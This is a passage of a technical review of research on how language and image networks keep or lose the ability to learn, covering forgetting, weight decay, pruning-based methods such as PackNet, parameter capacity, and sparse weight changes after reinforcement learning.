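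### Why the weights become more sensitive

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, give a useful approximation. Fine-tuning changes the weights by the weight difference $\Delta$. After long pretraining, the gradient of the loss on the original text is small, so the loss rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

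where $\kappa$ is the curvature of that loss in the direction of the change. Doubling the curvature doubles the forgetting, and moving the weights half as far cuts it to a quarter. When the researchers compared this formula with real fine-tuning runs, it usually overestimated the forgetting.

In the image networks, by contrast, too little curvature seemed to be one cause of plasticity loss. The two findings are compatible because they concern different data. A network could be slow to learn a new task because the loss on that task has low curvature, while its old skills are easy to damage because the loss on old text has high curvature.

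Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the curvature grows mainly because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In the simplified picture of training from the section on image networks, each step multiplies a component of the error by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the curvature. Training can't settle where $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, because the error grows there. That limit is 2,000 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 20,000 at 0.0001, so lowering the rate lets the network settle in sharper regions. Language models use a more complicated update rule, so the exact limit doesn't apply to them, but the same tendency might.

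To test this, Rofin and colleagues added noise to saved copies of five language models and measured how much their predictions changed. Two, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, had trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Their sensitivity to the noise stayed flat during the constant phase and rose sharply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped at that point. The researchers call this evidence correlational.

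Lowering the learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' controlled experiment, every model finished with a learning rate of zero, but sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. It also can't explain Zyphra's results, because those models trained at a constant rate after a short warm-up in each task. This is another reason to treat slower learning and greater forgetting as separate problems.

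Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters at various learning rates and found that, at the same training loss, the copies trained at lower rates kept more of their general skills. Using a lower rate can therefore avoid part of the damage when fine-tuning an overtrained model, although Springer and colleagues found that a rate low enough to protect old skills may also limit how well the model learns the new task.

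### Weight decay and flatter pretraining

Several changes to pretraining make a model easier to adapt, and the simplest is stronger weight decay. Each training step shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is now the strength of the decay. Developers usually set $\lambda$ to 0.1. At that strength and a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 6,900 steps. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.0 would reduce this to about 690 steps.

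In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned each on a range of tasks. Averaged over six sets of reasoning problems, performance after fine-tuning was best with a weight decay of 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.3 for a model pretrained on 140. Both values are well above the default.

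For the model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, stronger weight decay raised the pretraining loss from 2.609 at a strength of 0.1 to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. Yet the two versions with higher loss did noticeably better after fine-tuning. A developer who chose the strength by pretraining loss alone would have picked the version that did worst after fine-tuning.

The trade-off did not appear in the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, where a strength of 1.0 was best both before and after fine-tuning. The researchers warn that for very large models, or models trained for much longer, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than the gain in adaptability. A later summary, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), lists the effect on much larger models as an open question.

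They measure plasticity by how well a model performs after fine-tuning. This is useful to developers, but it can't distinguish faster learning from a better starting point. One of their own explanations points to a better starting point, since stronger weight decay let a simple linear classifier identify a text's topic or sentiment more accurately from the model's activations. Models trained with stronger decay also overfitted their training text less. A decay strength of 1.0 also roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine where attention goes.

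That last effect makes it harder to draw a simple link between unused directions and poor learning. In the image networks, a falling rank of the activations went along with a loss of plasticity, but here a lower rank in some of the weights went along with better results after fine-tuning. The experiments didn't test whether fine-tuning used the unused directions, so they don't show that those directions provide room for new skills.

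Training can also aim directly for flat regions of the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights that still work after small changes, but each step takes about twice as much computation. Watts and colleagues found that SAM reduced forgetting by up to 80% in small models. With SAM, fine-tuning a 60-million-parameter model on computer code raised its loss on ordinary text by 0.1 instead of 0.5. Higher learning rates and a shorter final phase of lowering them also reduced forgetting, even where they made the pretrained model slightly worse.

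The researchers then used SAM to train OLMo-2-1B, which had already seen 4 trillion tokens, on a further 50 billion. They trained a comparison model on the same data with the usual method. Before fine-tuning, the two had almost the same average score on standard tests (42.9 with SAM and 43.2 without). After fine-tuning on one set of maths problems, the SAM model's drop in performance was 31% smaller than the comparison model's. The drop was 22% smaller after fine-tuning on another set and 35% smaller after general instructions, but SAM gave no improvement after training on a collection of music data.

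### Partial reinitialisation with FIRE

A developer can also try to restore plasticity after pretraining. Unlike the recycling methods that reset individual neurons, the method in *FIRE* adjusts whole weight matrices. A weight matrix stretches its input in some directions and shrinks it in others. The method looks for the closest matrix $\tilde W$ that does neither:

$$\tilde W = W\,(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$$

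This keeps the directions that training has found but makes them all equally strong. Doing this exactly takes a lot of computation, so the method approximates it by dividing the matrix by its overall size and then repeating a quick step that changes each stretching factor $s$ to $1.5s - 0.5s^3$. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Weak directions take longer, so a factor of 0.05 would reach only 0.37 after the five repetitions used in the language test.

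The language test used a model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained first on a small collection of Wikipedia articles and then on a mix of those articles and a larger set of web pages. Continuing the first phase past the point where the model performed best led to worse results in the second. Applying FIRE between the phases prevented most of this decline and worked better than a carefully tuned version of Shrink and Perturb. FIRE added less than 1% to the training time.

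Resetting all the weights did worse than leaving the model alone, because the model had to relearn everything. In a language model, most of what later training builds on is in the existing weights, so any repair has to preserve them. The FIRE paper doesn't show that its method does this in a large model, and it assumes that the old training data is still available, but people who download a released model often don't have that data.

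### How much this matters for larger models

The closest thing to a practical test at larger scale suggests that the effects are modest. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, either lowering the learning rate in one of several ways or keeping it constant, and then fine-tuned them to follow instructions.

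With a constant learning rate, the 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining loss was 0.127 higher than with the best of the other schedules, or about 14% higher perplexity. But after fine-tuning, it scored 1.1 points higher on average across three tests. The gain for the 1-billion-parameter model was 0.3 points. When a second stage of pretraining on selected data was included, the gains were 0.8 and 1.1 points, and the advantage also held after training on 2 trillion tokens. The gains are consistent but small, and they measure overall quality after fine-tuning rather than how fast the models learned.

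No comparable test shows whether large models become slower to learn new material. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mention an earlier study of models with over a billion parameters, but it used only eight tasks. Their law predicts that such a model would begin to lose its ability to learn at 360 tasks, so the study's results would be little evidence either way.

Some released models may already be past the predicted onset. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, according to Springer and colleagues, while Zyphra's law puts the onset at about 10 trillion for a model with 8 billion parameters. If the law holds at that scale, Llama-3-8B would have learned a new language slightly better at an earlier stage of its training, but the difference would be too small to keep it from learning something new. The models kept learning in all these language experiments, whereas some of the image classifiers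 did no better than a linear network by the end. Long pretraining is therefore a poor reason to assume that a released model can't gain abilities.

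## Putting new tasks into freed or spare parameters

Researchers can train part of a trained network on a new task with little harm to its old ones, but they usually have to choose in advance which parameters may change. The clearest success came from freeing individual weights inside working neurons. Freeing whole neurons worked much less well. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't restrict which parameters change, and it often damages old skills even when the network has room for new ones.

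### PackNet

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, fitted four image tasks into one network. They started with VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and taught it to tell apart 200 kinds of birds, 196 models of car and 102 kinds of flowers. The method works as follows:

1. In every layer, set the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. For ImageNet, this was 50% or 75% of the weights.
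2. Retrain the remaining weights on the same task to repair the damage, then freeze them permanently.
3. Train the zeroed weights on the next task. The network still uses the frozen weights, but they can't change.
4. Zero the smallest 75% of the weights just trained, retrain the rest on the new task, and freeze them. Then return to step 3.

Each task has its own output layer and a mask that shows which weights it uses. When the network runs an old task, the mask switches off the weights later tasks added, so the old task's results stay exactly the same. The user has to say which task an image belongs to.

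A zeroed weight can learn straight away if it connects live neurons, just like the zeroed outgoing weights of a recycled neuron.

The table gives the accuracies, averaged for PackNet over all six orders of adding the three tasks.

| Task | New output layer only | PackNet, 50% of ImageNet weights removed | PackNet, 75% removed | Separate network for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 71.6% | 70.7% | 69.1% | 71.6% |
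| Birds | 63.2% | 74.3% | 75.1% | 77.4% |
| Cars | 43.6% | 81.9% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| Flowers | 79.5% | 89.9% | 90.3% | 91.4% |

The freed weights clearly helped, since accuracy on cars was only 43.6% when the network learned just a new output layer. The method also worked for a large task, recognising 365 types of scene from 1.8 million photographs, where accuracy was within 0.7 points of a separate network's. It did not depend on VGG-16 being unusually wasteful, since removing half the weights from two more compact networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a point.

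The freed weights were in use before pruning, though. Removing half of VGG-16's weights lowered its ImageNet accuracy by almost a percentage point, even after retraining. PackNet makes room by retraining the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones, which requires the original training data.

### How much room is left after each task

VGG-16 has about 134 million weights, not counting the output layer. If the first pruning frees a share $p_0$ of them and each later pruning frees a share $p$ of the weights just trained, the number still free after $n$ added tasks is

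$$134\text{ million} \times p_0 \times p^n$$

With $p_0 = 0.5$ and $p = 0.75$, this gives:

| Task | Weights the task keeps | Weights still free |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67 million | 67 million |
| First added task | 16.8 million | 50.3 million |
| Second added task | 12.6 million | 37.7 million |
| Third added task | 9.4 million | 28.3 million |

After four tasks, 21% of the weights are still free. Under this rule the free weights never quite run out, but each new task gets fewer of them. A tenth added task would have about 5 million weights to train and would keep 1.3 million of them.

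Tasks added later do somewhat worse. Accuracy on cars was 84.0% when Mallya and Lazebnik added it first, 81.7% when they added it second and 80.1% when they added it third. But a task may need fewer weights than they gave it. When they kept only 10% of the weights trained for the first added task, which is 5% of the network's weights, accuracy fell by about two points on cars and about half a point on birds and flowers. So few weights can be enough because the new task also uses what the network learned from ImageNet. A very different task would probably need more.

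Freeing whole neurons worked much less well than freeing individual weights. In an image network, a neuron's weights form a filter that the network applies across the picture. Mallya and Lazebnik could remove only about 30% of the filters before ImageNet accuracy fell substantially, and 3,730 of the 4,000 they removed were in the last few layers. That left little room in the early layers, where the new tasks needed it most. With one added task, accuracy was 64% on birds, barely better than training only a new output layer, and 65% on cars. Part of the gap is because the main method freed a larger share of the weights, 50%. Still, counting removable neurons would have greatly underestimated what this network could learn.

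### Training only the redundant units

The closest test of idle units in a language model comes from Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They scored each unit by how much its activation $a$ varies over a set of texts and how large its outgoing weights $v_k$ are:

$$\text{importance} = \text{variance of } a \times \sum_k v_k^2$$

This importance measure differs from the dormancy score. A neuron that always outputs 5 may be far from dormant, but its importance is zero because a constant could replace it.

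Li and Kim froze all of Llama-7B except the 20% of units with the lowest importance, then trained those units to follow instructions. They call such units an "alignment budget". Their aim was safety training, but this test used Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The table compares the result with fine-tuning all the weights.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | All weights trained | Only redundant units trained |
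|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 9.2% | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 32.2% | 37.8% | 33.7% |
| Helpfulness of first answer (out of 10) | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Helpfulness of second answer (out of 10) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The redundant units could evidently learn to follow instructions, and the model became better at maths instead of slightly worse. But it missed most of the gain on exam questions, and it trained for twice as many epochs. The comparison also lacks a model with a random 20% of units trainable, and following instructions may need so little new learning that almost any fifth of the network would be enough.

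### Resetting small weights before fine-tuning

Resetting dormant neurons during training restored some of the image and game networks' ability to learn. In *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026) tried a single reset just before fine-tuning. They reset the smallest 5%, 10% or 25% of the weights in three image models pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned the models on pictures of textures, brain scans or fruit.

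The best version of the reset beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.2 to 2.4 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In one case it also cut training from 218 epochs to 129. It did slightly worse than fine-tuning in the ninth combination, a small network on brain scans.

This is weak evidence that the reset activated idle weights. With twelve versions of the reset (three fractions of the weights to reset and four ways of choosing new values), the best would probably have beaten the baseline slightly even if none had any effect. Coetzer and colleagues report four of the accuracy gains as statistically significant, but one of these was only 0.16 points, while results varied by about 0.9 points between runs.

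The proposed explanation, that weights near zero get negligible gradients, is also doubtful. PackNet shows that a zero weight can learn if the neurons around it are live. The resets that worked set the small weights to the average of the pretrained weights, sometimes with a little noise. That average is usually close to zero, so the resets would hardly have changed the weights. Larger random values consistently made the results worse.

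### Memory slots that old text rarely uses

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a language model designed to have many rarely used parts. They replaced one feed-forward block of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million memory slots, each with a key and a value, both lists of numbers. For each token, the layer finds the best-matching keys, 32 for each of four heads, and adds up their values. A slot is much like a neuron, with the key as incoming weights and the value as outgoing weights, except that only the best matches fire.

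To teach the model something new, the researchers looked for slots that the new text used a lot and ordinary text seldom used. They scored slot $i$ as

$$\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j} \times \ln\frac{B + 1}{B_i + 1}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of times the new batch of text used the slot, $B$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary web text (1,000 here), and $B_i$ is how many of those used the slot. Suppose a slot accounts for 40 of 10,000 lookups in the new batch and appears in 9 of the 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.004 × ln(100.1), or about 0.018. A slot with 200 lookups that appears in every ordinary batch scores zero, so it probably serves some general purpose and stays frozen.

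For each batch, they trained only the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots, about 0.05% of the table. The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each from a batch of paraphrases. At the same level of learning, its score on a different set of factual questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for a standard model fine-tuned with LoRA and 89% for a standard model with all of its weights fine-tuned.

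Having a million slots was not enough to protect old knowledge. The model forgot more when Lin and colleagues chose slots only by how often the new text used them, and far more when they fine-tuned all its weights. The slots they trained also weren't necessarily empty, because a slot that ordinary text rarely uses could hold a rare fact. A test of better-known facts might not reveal its loss.

Researchers have so far used the method to teach models facts, and it requires a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports adding such layers to an already pretrained model, again with little forgetting.

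### Copying neurons to make more room

If reusing existing parameters does too much damage, a developer can add new ones. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues, 2026) copies every neuron in a feed-forward block and halves the outgoing weights of both the original and the copy. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 0.8 contributes 2.4 to the next layer. After copying, the original and the copy each contribute 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which still adds up to 2.4. The enlarged network therefore starts out computing the same function as before. The researchers then freeze the originals and train the copies, which start with useful weights instead of random ones.

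Gemma3-1B, enlarged with copies of its own neurons, did about as well as an ordinarily fine-tuned model on translation, science questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It kept nearly all its accuracy on a test of common sense, while ordinary fine-tuning on translation or sentence judging reduced that accuracy to almost zero. Copying the neurons in every layer added trainable parameters equal to about 60% of the model's original parameter count. Copying them in only nine or ten layers worked just as well and added half as many.

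Unlike in PackNet, freezing the originals doesn't guarantee that old skills survive, because the originals now supply only half of each block's output. The other half comes from copies that training can change, and no mask undoes those changes for old tasks. The evidence for retention comes mainly from one test of common sense, though the result also held for a 4-billion-parameter model.

For maths problems, however, Adila and colleagues got better results by training the incoming weights of both originals and copies while freezing all the outgoing weights. They conclude that demanding tasks need more added capacity. But under this procedure, an original and its copy have the same inputs, activations and outgoing weights, so they should get the same gradients and remain identical. The model would then gain almost no real capacity. Maths may instead have required changes to the original weights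 in many layers, which fits their finding that ordinary fine-tuning on maths makes complex changes in nearly every layer.

### Relearning after neurons are removed

Another way to look for spare capacity is to remove the neurons behind a skill and see whether others take over. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, did this with DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, and zeroed the top half. (Their numbering suggests that these "neurons" are elements of the lists passed between layers, not neurons in the feed-forward blocks.)

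The model's F1 score, which reflects both missed names and false alarms and is 1 for perfect performance, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It rose to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining on about 15,000 sentences, and to 0.928 after eight.

Before pruning, the neurons most closely tied to place names were concentrated in the last layer. After retraining, they were most common in layer 4 of 6, and many of them had already responded to related words. One neuron in layer 5 originally responded to words such as "Egyptian" and "Bronze". After two epochs it also responded to "Palestinian" and "Damascus", and by the eighth epoch "Bronze" was again among the words it responded to most strongly. The skill seems to have moved into neurons that were already in use, as superposition would allow, rather than into idle ones.

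Lo and colleagues warn that the link with earlier meanings is weak, since most neurons responded to similar words before and after retraining, whether or not they took on place names. The ranking also evidently failed to identify the most important neurons in DistilGPT2, another small model. Removing the half ranked most important lowered the F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Even after random removal, the model fully recovered within eight epochs.

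Later work confirms that pruned models often recover, including newer ones. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved clearly at maths and code when fine-tuned after neuron pruning. Removing more neurons generally made the models worse, but a 1.5-billion-parameter code model did better after losing 10% or 15% of its neurons than after losing 5%. However, *PASER* (2025) found that when pruning had effectively removed the pathways behind a skill, retraining improved that skill little, whatever data was used. Maths recovery was similarly incomplete after whole layers were deleted.

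Retraining can also restore a skill in its original location. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), researchers damaged a model's ability to compare numbers by training it on corrupted data. When they retrained it on clean data, the mechanism re-formed in the same attention heads. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that knowledge erased from a model's weights could return even after fine-tuning on unrelated material, with weight changes that largely reversed the erasure. Fast recovery is therefore poor evidence of spare capacity unless the old parts are truly gone, because training may otherwise be restoring a remnant of the skill.

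### How many bits a parameter can hold

A network's total storage capacity sets a rough upper limit on its spare room. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. The birth date was one of 67,200 possible dates, so it carries log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. The five facts together carry about 47 bits.

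Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold roughly 4 million of the biographies that contained these facts. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the older GPT-2 design stored about 1 bit per parameter. If seven-eighths of the training text was junk, its capacity for useful facts shown 100 times fell by a factor of 20, but marking the useful text with a special token limited the drop to a factor of 2.

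Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised (*How much do language models memorize?*). Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured memorisation by calculating how much shorter the data became when compressed using the model's predictions. As they increased the amount of data, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters memorised about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences' worth.

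These are the amounts training achieved, so the true limits could be higher. They also depend on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.78 bits per parameter in a different family of small transformers trained to memorise random labels.

The facts that a typical fine-tuning run might add take up a tiny share of what a model can hold. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits. Teaching it 100,000 facts of 50 bits each takes 5 million bits, or less than 0.02% of that capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, the share is 0.03%. At 0.05 bits, the rate for facts shown 100 times among mostly junk text, it is about 1.3%.

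These limits cover everything in the model, including what it already knows, so some or all of that room may already be taken. If each of Llama-3-8B's 15 trillion training tokens carried one bit of detail that general patterns couldn't predict, the training text contained over 500 times as much detail as the model could hold. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise individual texts until they run out of capacity, then begin to replace those details with general patterns. A heavily trained model may therefore have no unused capacity, but it could still learn new facts by overwriting unimportant details, such as the exact wording of an obscure web page.

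The number of spare bits in a model is also a poor guide to which skills it can learn. The rules for adding long numbers fit in very few bits, but a model with billions to spare may still fail to learn them from its training examples.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does with the room

To find out how much room is actually left, one can teach a model something new while penalising any change in what it already does. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, did this by having the model generate text before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, they minimised

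$$L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}}$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $L_{\text{replay}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on its own earlier text have drifted from the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A model with spare capacity should be able to make both small.

In one study, a 6-million-parameter model was pretrained mostly on English and then taught Spanish. After pretraining on 20 tokens per parameter, it could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, any improvement in Spanish made its English worse. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less. These results are good evidence that spare capacity exists and that long training uses it up, at least in very small models. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, which is between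 the 20 and 17,000 tested here.

Marek and colleagues also trained a released model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. With the penalty, the model learned Verilog and its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell. So this model did have room for a new skill, although multiple-choice tests could easily miss the loss of rarer knowledge.

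Without the penalty, the same model got worse on those tests. Ordinary fine-tuning also caused forgetting in a 205-million-parameter model trained on maths text, and replay prevented most of it. Forgetting therefore doesn't show that a model is full. The ordinary loss measures only performance on the new task, so training changes whichever weights help with it, including those that old skills depend on. Low-rank adapters don't reliably prevent forgetting. In the maths experiment, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

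To see where such changes go, Li and Kim classified the units of Llama-2-7B before and after its developers turned it into a chat model. About 15% of units were redundant beforehand, and roughly four-fifths of these were still redundant afterwards. The rest had become useful, but a similar number of useful units had become redundant, so the number of redundant units did not shrink. When Li and Kim fine-tuned the chat model on Dolly, another instruction dataset, about half of its redundant units became useful. Ordinary fine-tuning can evidently use redundant units, but the extent varies. Some of the movement may be noise, since a small shift in score could change the category of a unit near the dividing line.

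The Dolly run also affected units that were already in use. More than half of the units that had mattered only for safety began contributing to general tasks as well, even though about half of the redundant units stayed redundant. On one test, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose from 0.2% to 11.9%. When Li and Kim froze every unit that contributed to safety, leaving just over a quarter of the units trainable, the share rose only to 2.9%.

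## Reinforcement learning that seems to leave most weights untouched

After reinforcement learning, most of a language model's weights often look exactly as they did before, whereas supervised fine-tuning changes nearly all of them. Reinforcement learning does adjust nearly every weight, but many of the adjustments are too small to survive rounding, and the weights that stay the same are still in use. So the evidence doesn't show that the model has many weights it doesn't need, or that training stored the new skill in a small unused part.

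### Comparing models before and after training

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models with the versions they were trained from. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by at most 0.00001. By this test, 68.5% to 96% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. The researchers use "reinforcement learning" broadly, to include methods such as DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

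The changes occurred in all layers at similar rates, though the normalisation parameters hardly changed. The weight differences also had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. A change can be sparse and still have full rank. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with non-zero entries only on its diagonal has full rank, although 99.9% of its entries are zero.

We can't learn much from the high rank, because random noise has high rank too. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports the share of directions in which an update is at least 1% as strong as in its strongest direction. For a supervised update to Qwen2.5-0.5B, this share was 97%, almost the same as for noise (99.6%). With a 10% cutoff, it was 79% for the update and 96% for noise.

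Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the starting model with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. This worked at least as well as full training, with average accuracy of 41.9% instead of 40.3% for DPO and 72.2% instead of 69.8% for PRIME, a method that also rewards individual reasoning steps. The share of weights that ended within 0.00001 of their values after full training was 94% for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. These percentages overstate how closely the trained weights agreed, because they include the frozen weights, which match automatically since full training had not changed them either.

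Different runs also tended to change the same weights. When only the random seed differed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, 59% of the weights that DPO changed also changed under PRIME, compared with 23% expected by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text the model would be likely to write itself. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left about 7% unchanged. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference. Some of these comparisons used public models from different developers, so other training settings may also have differed.

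### Steps too small for the number format

Developers usually run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. The gap between neighbouring values therefore grows with the size of the number. If a program rounds each weight to the nearest value, a change is visible only if it is larger than about

$$|\Delta w| \approx \frac{|w|}{256}$$

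For a weight of 0.02, this is about 0.00008. If each training step moves the weight by 0.000003, it takes about 26 steps in the same direction before any change shows. The rule is accurate only to within a factor of two. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that starts exactly on one of them needs to move only 0.00006, which takes about 20 steps.

Steps of this size are normal in reinforcement learning, whatever the size of the gradient. Most developers use an optimiser called Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size:

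$$|\Delta w| = \eta\,\frac{|\text{average of } g|}{\sqrt{\text{average of } g^2}}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the gradient stays constant, the fraction equals 1, so the weight moves by $\eta$ per step even if the gradient is tiny. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the average in the numerator is close to zero and the weight hardly moves.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured gradients and weights while training five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems. At each step, about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. At their learning rate of 0.000003, a single step normally changes the bfloat16 value only of weights smaller than about 0.0008 in magnitude, and 95% to 98% of these models' weights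 were larger.

This contradicts Mukherjee and colleagues' estimate that about 72% of the weights in their PRIME run never received any update. More likely, most of those weights had gradients throughout but didn't move far enough in one direction for a change to show.

### Master copies

Small updates are not necessarily lost, because most training programs also keep a 32-bit master copy of every weight, which can record far smaller changes than bfloat16 can. At each step, the program adds the update to the master copy, then rounds the result to bfloat16 to run the model.

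In the earlier example of a weight of 0.02, the master copy reaches 0.02003 after ten upward steps, but the rounded weight hasn't changed. After about 20 steps, the master copy passes the midpoint between two bfloat16 values, and the rounded weight jumps by 0.00012. Without a master copy, the program would round the weight after every step, and it would never change.

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, trained a small Qwen model without a master copy of the weights and found that the share that never changed depended strongly on the learning rate. It was 99% at a rate of 0.0000005, about 90% at 0.000005 and 36% to 46% at 0.00005. The experiments included supervised fine-tuning as well as DPO, so very sparse changes are not unique to reinforcement learning.

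Keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights during training makes the change less sparse, but many weights in the released file still equal their starting values. Shiromani repeated the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B twice with 32-bit master copies. After rounding to bfloat16, about 48% of the weights were identical to their starting values, the same share as in the developers' release. Shiromani also measured the ratio of the update's effect on the model's outputs to the effect of a random change of the same size. Rounding changed that ratio by only about 3%.

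Early in training, rounding can matter much more. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026), a single training step in 32-bit precision raised a model's accuracy on 64 logic puzzles from 17% to 84%. In bfloat16, accuracy stayed at 19% for three steps. The learning rate was 0.000001, so most weights had probably moved by about a millionth or less. Weight changes that are almost all too small to register in bfloat16 can therefore greatly change behaviour. A gain this fast probably came from eliciting an ability the model already had rather than teaching it a new one.

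The rounded model does catch up, but Gao and Gao estimate that it runs 50 to 150 steps behind the master copy. In some runs, though, the master copy scored 12 to 50 points lower than the rounded version, which had generated the training answers. A developer who tests one version and releases the other could misjudge what the released model can do.

### Measuring the sparsity again

A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 is a poor test for bfloat16 weights. If a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, the test counts it as unchanged, although bfloat16 has over 100 distinct values in between. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a tolerance proportional to the weight instead. In their test, a weight $w$ that becomes $\hat w$ is unchanged if

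$$|\hat w - w| \le 0.001 \times \max(|w|, |\hat w|)$$

For weights stored in bfloat16, only identical values pass. The table gives some of their results.

| Model after training | Kind of training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 2.8% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning on maths | 53.8% |
| NV-ProRL (1.5B) | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, over 3,000 steps | 38.4% |
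| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B | Reinforcement learning on maths and code | 69.5% |
| UniReason-14B | Supervised | 18.8% |
| UniReason-14B | Reinforcement learning on maths | 68.3% |
| UloRL-A3B (30B) | Reinforcement learning on maths | 91.7% |

In the models Zhu and colleagues examined, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. This confirms the contrast that Mukherjee and colleagues reported, but the share of unchanged weights is lower in recent models, and in NV-ProRL most weights had visibly changed. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in their own training run, the sparsity of the weight updates largely disappeared.

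The choice of test probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, applied the older test to DeepScaleR and found 77.4% of weights unchanged, about 24 points more than Zhu and colleagues. That test's tolerance of 0.00001 can hide bfloat16 changes only in weights below about 0.002, because neighboring bfloat16 values above that size are more than 0.00001 apart. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a related model, only about 5% of weights are smaller than 0.0016. The two groups may also have counted different parts of the model or used files stored at different precision.

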